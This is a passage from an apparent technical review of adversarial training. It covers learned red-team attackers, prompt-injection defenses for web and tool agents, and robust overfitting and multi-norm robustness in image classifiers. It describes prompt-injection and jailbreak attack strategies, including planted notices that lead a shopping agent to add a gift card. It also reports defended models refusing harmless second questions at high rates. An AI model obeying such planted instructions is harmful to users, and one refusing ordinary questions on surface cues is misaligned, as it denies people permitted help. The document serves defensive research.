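Attack strategy collapse means that the attacker keeps using the same few strategies. To measure it, Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of persuasion, which makes 120 cells. If p is the share of attacks in each cell, H(p) is the entropy of those shares, −Σ p log p, which is larger when the attacks are more evenly spread. The attacker has collapsed if

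H(p) / log 120 < τ

for some chosen threshold τ, with most of the attacks in a small set of cells. An attacker that uses all 120 cells equally scores 1, one that uses 12 cells equally scores 0.52, and one that uses a single cell scores 0.

Defense adversarial forgetting means that old attacks start to work again. Take the attacks x that succeeded at an earlier training step t₀, and let ASR be the attack success rate when the same attack is repeated. The defender has forgotten if

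F(t₀, t) = the average over x of [ ASRₜ(x) − ASRₜ₀(x) ]

is larger than a chosen tolerance.

DACE has a remedy for each problem. The attacker earns a bonus for attacks in neglected cells. This bonus is the increase in entropy from the attack, divided by the largest increase possible from an attack in any cell. A successful attack in the emptiest cell earns the full bonus, and a failed one earns half. Rewording an attack earns nothing extra if the new version stays in a crowded cell.

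To counter forgetting, the system stores successful attacks and mixes them into the defender's training. Each stored attack has a count of successes s and failures f, and its estimated success rate is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). A new attack starts with one success, so its estimate is 2/3. The counts shrink by 10% each round, so old evidence matters less as the defender changes. To choose which attack to repeat, the system draws a random value around each estimate and takes the highest, so it also retries attacks whose danger is uncertain. It deletes an attack only when the estimate is below 0.45 and rests on more than two trials' worth of evidence, so one lucky refusal can't remove a new attack.

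Yu and colleagues removed each remedy in turn, using Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. The last column gives the success rate of disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public test set.

| Version | Cells used at step 300 | Step-100 attacks against the final defender | WildJailbreak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| No coverage bonus | 34.7% | 9.4% | 15.0% |
| No stored attacks | 99.1% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

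Each remedy mainly affects the problem it was designed for, which is good evidence that the two problems are distinct. The last column alone would not show this, because both incomplete versions score about the same there. However, each row comes from a single training run. The middle column also isn't quite F, because it doesn't subtract the earlier success rate and so includes attacks the defender never learned to resist. Forgetting is still the most likely explanation for the 24.5%, because in the same run attacks from step 300 succeeded only 12.8% of the time.

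An earlier system from several of the same researchers, *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), also trains an attacker and a defender in turn, but without the bonus or the stored attacks. Yu and colleagues tested its attacker on four chatbots that were not used in training. The attacker succeeded 43.9% of the time after 150 steps but 14.3% after 300, well below the 33.5% an untrained attacker achieved. DACE's attacker improved from 63.5% to 67.7% over the same period. MAGIC's decline resembles a 2017 finding by Tramèr and colleagues that attacks from an adversarially trained network became weaker against other networks too. The mechanisms differ, but testing the training attacks on a model that was not used in training exposes both problems.

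The formal definition is less good at exposing it. Over the final 15 steps of training, MAGIC's attacker used 45.8% of the cells and DACE's used 88.3%. Their entropy scores were 0.71 and 0.72, so a threshold on entropy would hardly separate them. The comparison isn't entirely even, because DACE's attacker declares its own strategy, while the researchers had to label MAGIC's attacks afterwards.

The variety DACE gets from covering its grid helps against attacks from outside the training loop, but not nearly enough. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated jailbreaking tool, had an attack success rate of 75.0% against untrained Qwen2.5-7B, 54.7% after MAGIC and 42.8% after DACE. Against attacks spread over several messages, which the grid doesn't describe, DACE lowered the success rate only from 94.9% to 79.1%.

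None of these defenders browses the web. A collapse with a single defender also occurred in GPT-Red (covered in a later section), so the problem is not confined to these two chatbot systems. AdvSim2Real includes a share of old attacks and a penalty for repetitive notices, much like DACE's two remedies. Without a grid, though, it is hard to know how many different tricks its attackers tried, since a hundred differently worded notices could all ask for the same £50 gift card.

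### Defenses that react to appearances

An attacker might use many strategies and still leave a recognisable trace on all of them. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing defenses against prompt injection rely on such traces. They applied StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that fine-tune a model on examples of planted instructions, to Llama 3 and Mistral, two older open-weight models. They then gave the defended models harmless prompts containing features common in attacks. They also tested five prompt guards, which are separate models that screen a prompt before the main model reads it.

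Li and colleagues' clearest finding is that defended models refused ordinary exam questions far more often when the questions came later in the prompt. Planted instructions often come late in a prompt, so the researchers put two questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones. For Mistral with SecAlign, the rates were 1.1% and 89.6%. The undefended models refused at most 4% in either position. When a prompt contained five questions, the later a question came, the less likely Mistral with StruQ was to answer it.

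This makes sense given the training data, because a second question added after the first looks much like a planted instruction, and a model trained to ignore late instructions will ignore the question too. The habit would seriously handicap a web agent, since everything on the kettle page comes after the user's request.

The evidence on trigger words is more mixed. Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks. (An honest review might advise shoppers to "ignore the delivery estimate".) Two of the prompt guards had refusal rates 40 and 49 points higher on these than on ordinary safe prompts. For the fine-tuned models, the change relative to the undefended model ranged from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 12.4. Even for the guards, the words were only part of the cause. LakeraGuard, the guard with the 49-point difference, still refused 47.7% of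 the prompts after the researchers removed the trigger words, down from 58.5%.

I find the third claim, that defended models do worse on unfamiliar topics, the weakest. Average accuracy on three exam sets fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ, and the other three combinations lost between 9 and 13 points. But the study has no matched set of familiar topics for comparison. Three of the four defended averages are also the same as those from the two-question test, so much of the drop may come from position. The first questions in that test are better evidence, because the defended models' accuracy on those from MMLU was 8 to 16 points lower than the undefended models'. Fine-tuning evidently did some general damage, but that may have nothing to do with topic.

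Li and colleagues studied question-answering models, not agents. The Autonomy Tax study, discussed later with reduced performance on ordinary tasks, examines defended agents.

### If every generated scam page sounds the same

Suppose a developer wants an agent to recognise fake kettle shops. One language model writes thousands of scam shops for training, and the honest shops are copies of real websites. The generated pages share a style. Perhaps they are all a little too polished, with three short benefits under each product and reviews of similar length.

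Training rewards the agent for stopping on the scams and buying from the honest shops. The agent could earn that reward by checking who receives the payment, but it could also earn it by recognising the generator's style, which is easier and works on every training page. This is close to label leaking, because the way the developer made the attack reveals the answer. More scams from the same generator won't help, and neither will a wider range of tricks if the generator writes them all in the same style.

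The two habits would lead to different behaviour on other pages:

| Kettle shop | Agent that reacts to style | Agent that checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scam from the training generator | Stops | Stops |
| Real honest shop | Buys | Buys |
| Honest shop from the training generator | Stops | Buys |
| Scam in a different style | Buys | Stops |

The first two rows are the training data, so only the other two can distinguish the agents. Honest shops from the same generator are the cleaner test of the two, since an agent might fail on a differently written scam just because the trick is new.

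The best version would use matched pairs, in which the generator writes one shop and the developer changes only the facts that make it fraudulent, such as a bank transfer to a private individual instead of an ordinary card payment. If the agent abandons both shops, it is probably reacting to style. Asking the generator separately for "an honest shop" would be riskier, because it might write honest shops in a noticeably different style that the agent could learn to recognise.

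None of the studies described so far trains an agent on generated scam pages and then runs this test. The mechanism is plausible, given how readily the defended chatbots reacted to position, but that evidence does not cover web agents.

The closest precedent is in DACE, where the attacker also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious, and the defender is rewarded for answering them. Half of the starting prompts were harmless. After training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 99.4% of the disguised harmless requests in WildJailbreak, up from 99.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.2% to 96.0%. Yu and colleagues did not train a version without the harmless prompts, so it's unclear how much those prompts contributed. Still, a web-agent developer could easily copy the idea by having the generator write honest shops for training as well as for the test, with different shops for each.

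Training against planted instructions needs a similar check, because an agent that sees only hostile notices in training may learn to ignore all notices. The developer could add a genuine notice to the kettle page, written in the attacker's usual style, saying that the buyer must choose a plug type before checkout, and then test whether the agent still completes the order.

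## Robust overfitting and the limits of a fixed stock of attacks

The failures in the previous section all began with poor training attacks, but image classifiers can also lose robustness when the attack is good. A network trained against PGD becomes more robust for a while. After that, its loss under attack keeps falling on the training images but rises on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

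Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network withstands the attack it was trained on but not a better search. In robust overfitting, training and testing use the same kind of PGD search, and only the images are new.

### A peak followed by a decline

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, with a cap of 8/255. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the robust error, which is the share of test pictures the network gets wrong under attack, reached its lowest point of 43.2%. It then climbed, and training ended at 51.4%. By that time the network made almost no errors on attacked training pictures, as Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*

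The same thing happened on three other datasets and with a second limit on the attacker. This limit caps the overall size of the alteration (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so the attacker can change a few colour values a lot or many slightly.

| Dataset | Limit on the attacker | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Each value | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
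| SVHN | Overall size | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Each value | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Overall size | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Each value | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Overall size | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | Each value | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | Overall size | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

Rice and colleagues obtained the ImageNet figures by further training networks that another group had released. The robust error still varied a lot from epoch to epoch at the end of those runs, so the size of the increase is approximate.

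This surprised researchers because ordinary networks rarely behave this way. Developers usually train them for as long as they can, and accuracy on new pictures keeps rising slowly. Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate more gradually, which gave a smoother curve but the same decline and a worse peak. Larger networks had lower robust error throughout, but their performance also declined after peaking.

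### Why early stopping matched the other remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep a copy of the network from its peak. To find the peak without looking at the test pictures, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training pictures and measured the robust error on them during training. The copy they chose had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, and the best copy chosen with hindsight had 46.7%. (This network was smaller than the one in the table above.)

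They then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the same network:

| Remedy | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of parameters | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the squared size of parameters | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Blanking out a patch of each picture | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Blending pairs of pictures and their labels | 46.3% | 49.1% |
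| 500,000 extra pictures, labelled by a classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Early stopping did so well because only the extra pictures improved the peak by more than 0.4 points, as the first column shows. The other remedies at best reduced the later decline, which early stopping avoids altogether. Stronger penalties prevented the decline but also made the network perform worse overall. With the extra pictures, the network had a much better peak and no steady decline, but its robust error fluctuated so much between epochs that choosing a good moment to stop still helped.

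Early stopping also changed how researchers saw several years of apparent progress. TRADES, a training method that balances the loss on clean and attacked images, had a published robust error of 43.4%, which looked like a clear improvement on plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of its schedule, its error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point and tested the same way, reached 42.3%. The published comparison had used TRADES at its best point but PGD training after its performance had declined. Anyone comparing two ways of training web agents could make the same mistake.

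### Explanations

One explanation is a shortage of data. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that a classifier needs much more data to be robust on new pictures than to be accurate on them. The benefit from the 500,000 extra pictures fits this explanation, as do the later results with generated pictures.

But a shortage of data doesn't explain why the decline depends on the strength of the attack, which here means how much the attacker may change the image, not how well it searches. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with caps on pixel changes ranging from 0 to 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, and tested each version with the cap it had trained on. Robust overfitting was absent with small caps and severe with large ones.

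Yu, Han and colleagues then looked at the loss on individual attacked pictures. Nearly all of the training pictures had a small loss under weak attacks, while strong attacks produced a mixture of small and large losses. To find out which group caused the overfitting, they kept the cap at 8 and removed one group at a time. The network still overfitted without the large-loss pictures, but not without the small-loss ones. The most harmful pictures were those that had been hard earlier and became easy after the learning rate fell. As the network becomes more robust, some attacks on it become weaker, and further training on these seems to do harm.

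Throwing pictures away makes the shortage of data worse, so Yu, Han and colleagues proposed keeping the easy ones and raising their loss, for instance by perturbing the network's parameters. They report that this removed robust overfitting and improved robustness without additional data. The cause of robust overfitting is still disputed. They cite another 2022 study that attributes it to the large-loss pictures, which a network may be able to fit only by memorising them.

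Shi and colleagues proved that fitting the attacked training data almost perfectly need not be harmful. If the classes are well separated, the labels are reliable and the cap is small enough, infinitely many networks fit the data this well and are also robust on new data. The classes in CIFAR-10 seem far enough apart, since pictures from different classes differ by several times the usual cap. However, the proof establishes only that such networks exist, and PGD training evidently tends to find others. Even these ideal networks make more errors under attack than on clean data.

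### What more data has achieved

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers started generating more. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used an image generator trained only on CIFAR-10. Their largest network reached a robust accuracy of 65.54% with one million generated pictures, 67.92% with five million and 70.69% with 50 million. They also trained for longer when they had more pictures, so the gains did not come from the extra data alone. The best earlier result for a network of this design without generated pictures was 57.14%.

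The quality of the pictures mattered as much as the quantity. On a smaller network, one million pictures from the new generator gave 63.35%, almost the same as another group got with 100 million from an older one. Wang, Pang and colleagues also report that the generated pictures eliminated robust overfitting. The generator was trained on the same 50,000 photographs, but it could still help because a network that keeps seeing new pictures has much less opportunity to memorise them.

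Bartoldson and colleagues went further, training networks that saw almost every picture only once. They used the results to predict how robustness depends on the size of the network and on the number and quality of the pictures. Their best network, trained on 300 million pictures, was about three points more robust than the one trained on 50 million. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, roughly their estimate of human performance. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. More data therefore keeps robustness from declining, but achieving high robustness this way takes a very large amount of computation.

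The returns from more data look small outside CIFAR-10 too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks were visible changes such as overlaid shapes and altered colours. On average, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the attack success rate, so the paper's formula gives a rate of about 36% for the smallest dataset and 23% for the largest. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4-point drop, but larger models also tended to have more data, and these two figures do not separate the effects. The best model used less than 1% as much data as two of its closest rivals, but its data was carefully selected. Most of the models had no adversarial training, so the study measures the general value of data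 and provides little evidence about robust overfitting.

### Pages, tasks and attackers

PGD computes a new attack on every picture in every epoch, so the networks that Rice and colleagues studied saw the same pictures repeatedly but had no fixed list of attacks to memorise. Training a web agent can repeat more than one part of the data, and the agent can overfit to each part separately.

A web agent can overfit to its training pages. If every planted instruction in training appears in a customer review, the agent may learn to ignore reviews, and then obey the same instruction when it appears in a new shop's delivery information.

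An agent can also overfit to its training tasks. If it has only practised buying household goods, it may learn to treat any extra item in the basket as suspicious. When a user asks it to book a train journey, it may refuse to add the seat reservation that the ticket requires, or accept a useless insurance policy because it has never had to judge one.

Finally, the agent can overfit to the attacker it trains against. If that attacker always addresses "AI shopping assistants", the agent may rely on the phrase to recognise attacks. Another attacker could then get it to add the £50 gift card to the basket by describing the card as a normal checkout step.

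These problems have different solutions. If an agent has seen only six websites, training it on ten thousand new notices from the same attacker won't help. Adding a thousand websites won't help much either if one attacker still writes every notice. A developer can't tell from a single score on unfamiliar hostile pages which of the three problems is responsible.

Many developers use a fixed stock of attacks, which makes the last kind of overfitting more likely. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), companies and academic researchers commonly run an automated attacker against the original model, collect the attacks that work, and then train on them. The attacks are therefore selected against the original model, which starts to change as soon as training begins. Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in chatbots, where attackers overfit to obsolete weaknesses while defenders lag behind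 new threats. Their system continuously trains one model as both attacker and defender.

### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

An attacker can keep writing new attacks after it has stopped learning. The cleanest comparison of attackers that do and don't keep learning is in *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which trained an agent that uses software tools such as search and calendars. The attacker writes a complete task, including the user's request, the descriptions of the tools and the results the tools return. In one version the attacker learned alongside the agent, and in another it was frozen after its initial training but kept writing new tasks. Both the attacker and the agent started from Qwen3-8B.

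| Training | Attack success, Agent-SafetyBench | Attack success, MSB | Clean tasks completed, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.11% | 60.43% | 30.28% |
| Frozen attacker | 31.01% | 38.64% | 30.89% |
| Learning attacker | 22.91% | 32.89% | 36.70% |
| Learning attacker, weighted tasks | 17.84% | 31.25% | 43.72% |

The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, which differ only in whether the attacker learned. Training on new attacks from a frozen attacker produced most of the improvement over no training, and letting the attacker learn reduced attack success by a further 8 points on one test and 6 on the other. The method in the last row also gives more weight to tasks on which the agent's attempts received different scores. This weighting addresses the problem, also present in AdvSim2Real, that an agent learns nothing from an attack if all its attempts score the same.

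Letting the attacker learn made less difference on AgentDojo, a test of planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 22.20% of the time without training, 6.71% with the frozen attacker and 6.18% with the full system. The full system did complete more of its users' tasks under attack, 66.52% compared with 61.43%.

ARLAS, described by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, is closer to the web agents considered here. The agent works on simplified web pages and holds made-up personal details such as a password. At each step, the attacker adds text to the page to try to get the agent to reveal them. ARLAS saves every version of the attacker and picks one at random for each of the agent's attempts, to prevent the kind of forgetting seen in DACE. The attacker always trains against the latest agent.

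The untrained Gemma 3 12B model revealed personal details 55% of the time against the final ARLAS attacker, on tasks not used in training. The rate was 41% after training against only the latest attacker, 39% after training against a frozen attacker and 34% after training against all past versions. This test favours ARLAS because its agent had trained against versions of the same attacker.

On AgentDojo, where both the tasks and the attacks were new, the differences nearly disappeared. Attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against the untrained model, 5.4% after ARLAS, 6.5% after training against the frozen attacker, and 6.6% after training against only the latest attacker. The paper concludes that training against past attackers is critical. But SPAG, an earlier method that the researchers adapted for comparison, also trains only against the latest attacker, and its attack success rate was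 5.4%, the same as that of ARLAS.

The third system, RETA, does well with a fixed stock of attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an attacker against an untrained model, saved every injection that worked and then trained the defender on the collection. The attacker never runs against the defender. Like DACE's attacker, it earns a reward for variety. Instead of a fixed grid, RETA uses a language model to summarise the strategy behind each injection, and the reward is larger if the strategies found so far do not explain the injection well.

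A pilot experiment shows why He and colleagues added this reward. When they expanded a set of hand-written attacks with injections from an attacker rewarded only for success, most of the new injections followed two templates. After training on these, Qwen3-4B became more vulnerable to one unfamiliar family of attacks, which succeeded 30.7% of the time instead of 25.7%. But average attack success across all five unfamiliar families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The training therefore generalised unevenly, and calling the result a failure to generalise, as they do, is too strong.

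A broader stock of attacks helps most clearly against a search that adapts its injections to the trained defender. He and colleagues tested this search on only 40 cases, chosen because the untrained model was vulnerable to them. It succeeded in 20 cases (50.0%) after the defender trained on hand-written attacks alone, and in seven (17.5%) after the defender trained on the attacker's collection. Its success fell to three cases (7.5%) when training also rewarded the defender for completing the user's task and for checking each action against the user's request.

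These results suggest that a fixed stock of attacks is limited mainly by how little it covers. Using an attacker that learns and rewarding variety in the attacks are two ways to extend that coverage, but nobody has yet compared them on the same agent.

### Looking for the decline in agents

To find robust overfitting in an agent, a developer would plot attack success on unfamiliar tasks at many points during training, using the same attacker each time, and compare it with attack success on the training tasks. None of these studies does quite that. ARLAS comes closest, with a test of five versions of each agent against the final attacker on unfamiliar tasks:

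| Version of the agent | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55% | 12% |
| After imitating a larger model | 53% | 11% |
| After 5 adversarial rounds | 45% | 14% |
| After 10 rounds | 42% | 10% |
| After 15 rounds | 37% | 17% |

Gemma improved at every stage. There is little evidence that Qwen's final rise from 10% to 17% was the beginning of a decline. Against the attacker saved after round 10, Qwen's rate hardly changed over the same period. The final attacker had also been trained against the latest Qwen agent, so the rise may only reflect that agent's particular weaknesses. Without figures for the training tasks, we cannot tell whether the two curves separated.

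The other evidence agrees with Gemma's. In AgentSafeEvo, later versions of the agent resisted every saved attacker better than earlier versions did, on 100 starting scenarios kept out of training. AdvSim2Real's agent also did slightly better against Kimi-K3 after three adversarial rounds than after one. In RETA, attack success rises from 20% to 25% over successive phases when the attacker has no reward for variety. But each phase trained a new defender, so the rise reflects worsening training attacks rather than a defender that had trained for too long.

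So these experiments do not show the decline that Rice and colleagues found in classifiers. There are some reasons to think agents might really avoid it.

First, reinforcement learning stops using attacks that have become too easy. Once the agent resists an attack and completes the task every time, its scores are all equal, so it learns nothing more from that attack. By contrast, an image classifier keeps training on every picture, including the easy ones that Yu, Han and colleagues blame for robust overfitting.

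This protection is incomplete. ARLAS and AgentSafeEvo divide each attempt's difference from the average score by the standard deviation. If 15 of 16 attempts score +1 and one scores −1, the failed attempt gets an adjusted score of about −3.9 and each success gets about +0.26. An attack that rarely works can therefore still have a strong effect on training until it stops working completely.

New training material should help too, if more than the attacks are new. PGD generates new attacks throughout training, but classifiers still overfitted because they saw the same images repeatedly. They stopped overfitting when the images were new as well. By analogy, an agent probably needs new pages and tasks along with new attacks. Systems that write them, such as AdvSim2Real and AgentSafeEvo, could provide an endless supply, although the pages might all resemble each other.

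A less encouraging possibility is that nobody has trained agents for long enough to see a decline. The CIFAR-10 network improved for about 100 passes through its data before it declined. ARLAS ran for 15 rounds, and He and colleagues limited each stage of RETA to 250 steps because of the cost. A longer run on a small set of websites might well show a similar peak and decline. Robust overfitting in web agents is plausible, but no one has measured it yet.

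### The held-out sets a developer would need

For a classifier, 1,000 held-out images were enough to choose when to stop training. An agent needs several held-out sets so that, if robustness falls, the developer can tell what the agent has overfitted to.

| Held-out set | Pages | Tasks | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pages | New | Familiar | Familiar |
| New tasks | Familiar | New | Familiar |
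| New attacker | Familiar | Familiar | New |
| Everything new | New | New | New |
| No attack | New | New | None |

If attack success rises on the first set while it falls in training, the agent is overfitting to its training pages, and the developer should add websites. A rise on the second or third set likewise indicates overfitting to the training tasks or attackers, and the developer should add more of those. The fourth set is the best guide to when to stop training, because a deployed agent will meet new websites, tasks and attackers at once. The last set shows whether the agent resists attacks by giving up on its tasks. It can't replace the others, because an agent can become less robust while its performance on clean tasks stays the same.

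When testing an agent on new deceptive pages, it's safer to set aside whole templates or websites, and to use an attacker based on a different model, than to set aside pages at random. If a developer generates 10,000 pages from 20 templates and sets aside 1,000 at random, the agent will have trained on every template in the held-out set.

The attackers in these sets also have to stay the same throughout training. In ARLAS, when each version of the Gemma agent faced the attacker from the same round, attack success rose from 24% after five rounds to 31% after ten and 37% after fifteen. A developer watching only those figures would have stopped training early, although the agent was improving against any fixed attacker.

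The sets must be large enough to show a decline of realistic size. On CIFAR-10 the robust error rose by 8 points, which would be about three cases in a test of 40 like RETA's, and chance alone could easily produce that. A few hundred tasks, each attempted several times, would be more reliable, but running an agent on a whole task takes far more computation than classifying a picture. To limit the computation, developers could test every version of the agent on the fourth and fifth sets and use the other three only when robustness falls.

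## Robustness limited to the manipulations used in training

A new kind of manipulation is a harder test for a model than a new attacker who uses a kind already used in training. An image classifier trained against one kind of change often has little robustness to another, even when researchers knew about both kinds beforehand. Web pages allow many more kinds of manipulation than images do, and the systems that train web agents cover only some of them.

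### Three ways to measure a change

Researchers usually measure the size of a change to a picture in one of three ways. If an attacker changes three colour values by 3, −4 and 0, then:

- the largest change is 4
- the total change is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7
- the Euclidean distance is √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5

These are the L∞, L1 and L2 norms. The 8/255 cap applies to the largest change, and the "overall size" limit in the robust overfitting experiments applies to the Euclidean distance.

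Limiting the change to each colour value allows different attacks from limiting the total change across the image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If each ranges from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each value by at most 0.03 can make a total change of about 92. An attacker limited to a total change of 12 can't do that, but can change 12 values from 0 to 1, which the per-value limit forbids. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so the min-max objective for one gives no guarantee of robustness to the other.

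### Changing the kind of attack

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained the same type of network against each kind of change separately. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03 on the largest change, 0.5 on the Euclidean distance and 12 on the total change. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the network withstands all three kinds of attack.

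| Trained against | Clean | Largest change | Euclidean distance | Total change | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Euclidean distance | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Total change | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Some robustness transfers to other kinds of attack. The network trained with the cap was 57.3% accurate against Euclidean attacks, nearly as accurate as the network trained against them, but only 16.0% accurate against attacks that change a few values a lot.

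The third network did badly even against total-change attacks, the kind it was trained on. It withstood PGD reasonably well but failed against attacks that don't use gradients, which is a sign of gradient masking. Training against total-change attacks doesn't always fail this way. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) used smaller limits and a different search, and its network scored 66.2% against total-change attacks and 53.4% against attacks with a cap of 4/255.

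On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the differences are larger. Maini and colleagues' network trained with a cap of 0.3 scored 90.3% against the kind of attack used in its training, 13.6% against Euclidean attacks and 4.2% against total-change attacks. They also quote results for two versions of a classifier that Schott and colleagues designed to resist several kinds of attack. One version scored 77% against largest-change attacks and 39% against Euclidean attacks. The other scored 8% against largest-change attacks and 80% against Euclidean attacks.

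### Larger changes of the same kind

Robustness also depends on the size of the training attacks. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with different caps and tested each network at every cap:

| Training cap | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
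| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Random | 87.6% | 83.8% | 67.0% | 39.2% |

Accuracy declines steadily as attacks grow beyond the size cap used in training. Training with the largest cap protects best against large attacks but lowers accuracy on clean and slightly altered pictures. Drawing the cap at random for each picture is a reasonable compromise.

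Hou and Liu propose a network that takes the size of the attack as a second input and adjusts to it. It scored 93.9% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 45.2% at 8/255, slightly better than the specialist. A defender would rarely know the size of an attack in advance, but Hou and Liu report that the network also copes with a wrong setting. It was less successful on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of pictures, where the larger version scored 21.8% at 8/255 and the specialist 39.6%.

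Results for much larger changes are harder to interpret. *Not So Robust After All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2023) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks that cap the largest change to any colour value. Its accuracy was 68.3% with a cap of 0.025 and 5.2% with a cap of 0.25. The larger cap lets the attacker change every colour value by up to a quarter of its full range. That may be enough to hide what the picture shows, so the original label may no longer be right.

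They also found that total-change attacks had no effect on this network, which they regard as important evidence of generalisation. But they limited the total change to 0.5, whereas Maini and colleagues allowed 12, so the attacks may have been too weak.

### How one kind of robustness can rule out another

Tramèr and Boneh constructed a simple example in which a classifier can't resist two kinds of attack at once. The example builds on a model that Tsipras and colleagues had used to study clean accuracy.

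As an illustration, suppose every example belongs to class +1 or class −1, and the classifier receives one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue equals the class 95% of the time. Each weak clue is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but its average is 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1. The sum of the weak clues averages 300 for class +1, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses only the sign of this sum is right 99.9% of the time.

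One attacker may change every input by up to 0.06. This hardly affects the strong clue, but it can lower the average sum of the weak clues from 300 to −300. A classifier that relies on that sum then gets almost everything wrong.

Another attacker can make a total change of 2, which is enough to turn the strong clue from +1 to −1 but moves the sum by at most 2. A classifier that relies on the strong clue fails, while the one that relies on the sum is barely affected.

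Combining the clues doesn't solve the problem. In the general version, the weak clues average η or −η, where η shrinks as the number of clues grows. The first attacker may change each clue by up to 2η, and the second may change the clues by a total of up to 2. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always answering "+1".

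A similar proof covers small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong clue by moving it to an unknown position among the weak ones. These proofs apply only to the artificial example, and the conflict on real pictures is much milder. On CIFAR-10, networks trained against a single type of attack scored 71.0% against changes capped at 4/255 per pixel and 66.2% against attacks with a cap on total change. If the two goals didn't conflict, one network could have scored up to 66.2% when the attacker chose the more damaging attack for each picture. The best network trained against both scored 61.1%.

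### Training against several kinds at once

The simplest ways to train against several attacks are to run each one separately and train on all the results, or only on the most damaging one. Maini and colleagues instead built a single attack, multi steepest descent. At each step, it tries one change of each kind, brings each result back within the limit for that kind, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The next step starts from that result, so the search can switch between kinds of change.

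| Training on three kinds of attack | Clean | Largest change | Euclidean distance | Total change | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Most damaging result | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

All three methods beat the best specialist's 27.5% accuracy against the full set of attacks. Multi steepest descent was moderately less accurate than specialists on other measures. It scored 2.7 points below the largest-change specialist against largest-change attacks, and its clean accuracy was 2.2 points below that specialist's and 9.1 points below the Euclidean specialist's.

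The two simpler methods were less reliable. Training on the most damaging result did better than the other simpler method on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it exceeded 40% robust accuracy in only about 10% of the training settings tried, while multi steepest descent reached 58.4%.

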